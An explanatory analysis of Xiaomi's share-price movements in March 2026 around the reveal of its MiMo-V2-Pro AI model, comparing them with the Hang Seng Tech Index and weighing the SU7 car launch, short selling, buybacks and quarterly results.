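The reveal probably came after the Hong Kong market closed at 4 pm on Wednesday 18 March, so Thursday was the first full day for investors to respond. Xiaomi's shares rose by as much as 5.8 per cent during trading, while the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks 30 large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, fell by more than 2 per cent.

Trading Economics' *Xiaomi Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026) recorded a price of HK$36.88 that Thursday. AASTOCKS's *HSI Closes Down 223 Pts as BABA/ XIAOMI Subtract* reports that the shares fell by HK$3.12 on Friday to close at HK$33.20, so they must have closed at HK$36.32 on Thursday. AllMind's *Xiaomi shares slide nearly 7% after updated SU7 launch* reports a 6.9 per cent fall to HK$33.80 earlier on Friday, which implies the same Thursday close.

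If the 5.8 per cent figure was based on a peak of HK$36.88, the shares had closed at about HK$34.86 on Wednesday and finished Thursday up about 4.2 per cent. The table compares the shares' changes on three days with those of the index. Thursday's index figure comes from the index levels in AASTOCKS's reports.

| Day | Xiaomi's close | Change | Hang Seng Tech Index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
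| Monday 16 March | HK$35.20 | +5.6% | +2.7% | +2.9 points |
| Thursday 19 March | HK$36.32 | About +4.2% | −2.2% | About +6.4 points |
| Friday 20 March | HK$33.20 | −8.6% | −2.5% | −6.1 points |

The shares kept falling. On 23 March they touched HK$31.00, which Trading Economics lists as the lowest price since December 2024. Xiaomi bought back shares that day at HK$31.80 to HK$32.08, according to Tiger Brokers' *XIAOMI-W Executes HK$100 Million Share Buyback on March 23* (2026). On 13 April the price reached a new low of HK$30.46.

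### Did the reveal cause the rise?

The reveal was good news for Xiaomi, so it could explain the rise in the shares, and the timing fits. AASTOCKS's *HSI Dives 432 Pts at Midday as TENCENT Slides* mentions the release of MiMo-V2-Pro and the rise in the same sentence but gives no evidence that one caused the other.

Subtracting the index's change from Xiaomi's removes the effect of factors that moved Hong Kong technology shares generally. On Thursday these included attacks on gas facilities in the Middle East and a forecast of fewer interest rate cuts in America. Without such news, Xiaomi's shares might have risen by more than 4.2 per cent.

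The subtraction assumes that Xiaomi normally moves one for one with the index. If its shares usually move 1.3 per cent when the index moves 1 per cent, they would have been expected to fall about 2.8 per cent on Thursday, and the unexplained gain was about 7 percentage points instead of 6.4. Xiaomi is also part of the index, so its rise slightly reduced the index's fall.

The index's fall was not purely a matter of the general market, either. Tencent, one of its largest members, was down 5.9 per cent at midday after suggesting that it might buy back fewer shares because of its AI investments. Part of what looks like Xiaomi's strength on Thursday was therefore Tencent's bad news. Comparing Xiaomi with individual companies gives a range of answers:

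| Midday, 19 March | Change |
|---|---|
| Xiaomi | +4.3% |
| BYD (cars) | +1.3% |
| Hang Seng Tech Index | −1.6% |
| Tencent | −5.9% |
| Knowledge Atlas (the listed name of Zhipu AI) | −8.3% |
| MiniMax (AI models) | −11.8% |

Xiaomi's shares did 3 points better than BYD's and 16 points better than MiniMax's, and Xiaomi competes with both companies. Zhipu and MiniMax probably fell because investors were selling AI shares more generally, though investors might also have seen MiMo-V2-Pro as a threat to them. The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX fell by 10.5 per cent the same morning, and a new rival to Zhipu would hardly hurt a chip designer.

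Such comparisons cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news about Xiaomi itself. The company was due to launch a refreshed version of its SU7 car on Thursday, and some investors may have bought shares hoping it would succeed. AASTOCKS reports the car's price and the 60-billion-yuan pledge in its account of Friday's trading, so the launch probably took place after Thursday's close. If so, the price and the pledge cannot explain Thursday's rise, but expectations about the car still could.

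The shares were also recovering from a fall of about 45 per cent. Sharp rebounds are common after a fall of that size, because some buyers think the price has dropped too far. Xiaomi's rebound began before the reveal. AASTOCKS's *HSI Up 368 pts; HSTI Up 133 pts; XIAOMI Up over 5%* records a 5.6 per cent gain on 16 March, when the public still did not know who had made Hunter Alpha. That was a larger percentage gain than Thursday's, though the index was also rising that day.

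Short sellers also held a large position in Xiaomi. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less. Someone who sold at HK$34.86 was losing HK$2.02 a share when the price reached HK$36.88. Some short sellers buy shares back to limit such losses, which pushes the price up further, so modest good news can cause a large rise. According to AASTOCKS, short sales made up 43 per cent of Friday's trading in Xiaomi, but that figure counts new short sales during the day, not the total outstanding or how many short sellers bought shares back on Thursday.

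Xiaomi's share buybacks may also have supported the price. It repurchased about 130.5 million shares for HK$4.7 billion between 1 January and 20 March, under programmes unrelated to MiMo.

The reveal probably caused part of the rise. A gap of 6.4 points from the index is large even for a volatile share, and the reveal was the main new information about Xiaomi that morning. Daily prices can't show how large that part was. Minute-by-minute prices would help a little if they showed a jump just after the announcement, but it seems to have come when the market was closed.

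Xiaomi's shares soon lost any gain they had made from the model. By Friday's close they were about 4.8 per cent below Wednesday's estimated close, while the index had fallen 4.6 per cent over the same two days.

### Friday's fall and the cost of the car

Analysts mostly blamed Friday's fall on the SU7. The brokerage Motilal Oswal says in *Xiaomi shares drop on margin fears amid EV expansion* (2026) that the upgrades cost 20,000 yuan more per car, while Xiaomi raised the price by only 4,000. If the 20,000 is Xiaomi's own extra cost, the company earns 16,000 yuan less on each car. On every 100,000 cars sold, that comes to 1.6 billion yuan, a tenth of what Lei planned to spend on AI in 2026.

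AASTOCKS describes the same price as a cut of 6,000 to 10,000 yuan. Both accounts are right, because Xiaomi had announced a higher price when it began taking advance orders. Dolphin Research's *Xiaomi (Spring Launch)* (2026) confirms that all three versions cost 4,000 yuan more than the old ones. Investors who had based their forecasts on the advance-order price had to lower them on Friday.

Xiaomi reports more than 15,000 firm orders for the car in the first 34 minutes and more than 30,000 within three days, so weak demand was not obviously the problem. AllMind also mentions profit-taking, in which people who bought shares before the launch sell them afterwards.

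Xiaomi's pledge to spend at least 20 billion yuan a year on AI may also have contributed. Investors had sold Tencent shares a day earlier because the company put AI ahead of buybacks. The launch could thus have raised Xiaomi's shares on Thursday, when investors learned that it had a strong model, and lowered them on Friday, when they learned of its spending plans.

### Goldman Sachs and the results of 24 March

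Goldman Sachs expected the AI spending to reduce Xiaomi's near-term profit but recommended the shares. According to CraftRigs, the bank called Xiaomi a "physical AI leader" and raised its 12-month price target to HK$41, about 13 per cent above Thursday's close. These views are compatible because a company pays for researchers and chips years before it knows whether they will bring in customers.

Xiaomi's accounts support the near-term part of Goldman's view. The segment that contains cars and AI made its first annual operating profit in 2025, and it was only 0.9 billion yuan. An extra billion of AI costs in that segment, with no new income, would have wiped it out. The company as a whole had more room, with an adjusted net profit of 39.2 billion yuan, but its older businesses were shrinking. Garg (2026), in *Xiaomi’s Q4 growth to cool as core devices falter*, gave analysts' average forecasts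 for the last quarter of 2025, which Xiaomi reported on 24 March:

| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 118.5 billion yuan | 116.9 billion yuan |
| Growth in revenue | +9% | +7.3% |
| Smartphone revenue | −11% | −13.6% |
| Revenue from home devices and lifestyle products | −13% | −20.3% |

Adjusted net profit for the quarter fell 24 per cent to 6.3 billion yuan. At 20 billion yuan a year, the AI plan would cost about 5 billion a quarter, although Xiaomi's expenses already included some of that, and some may be for equipment whose cost can be spread over several years.
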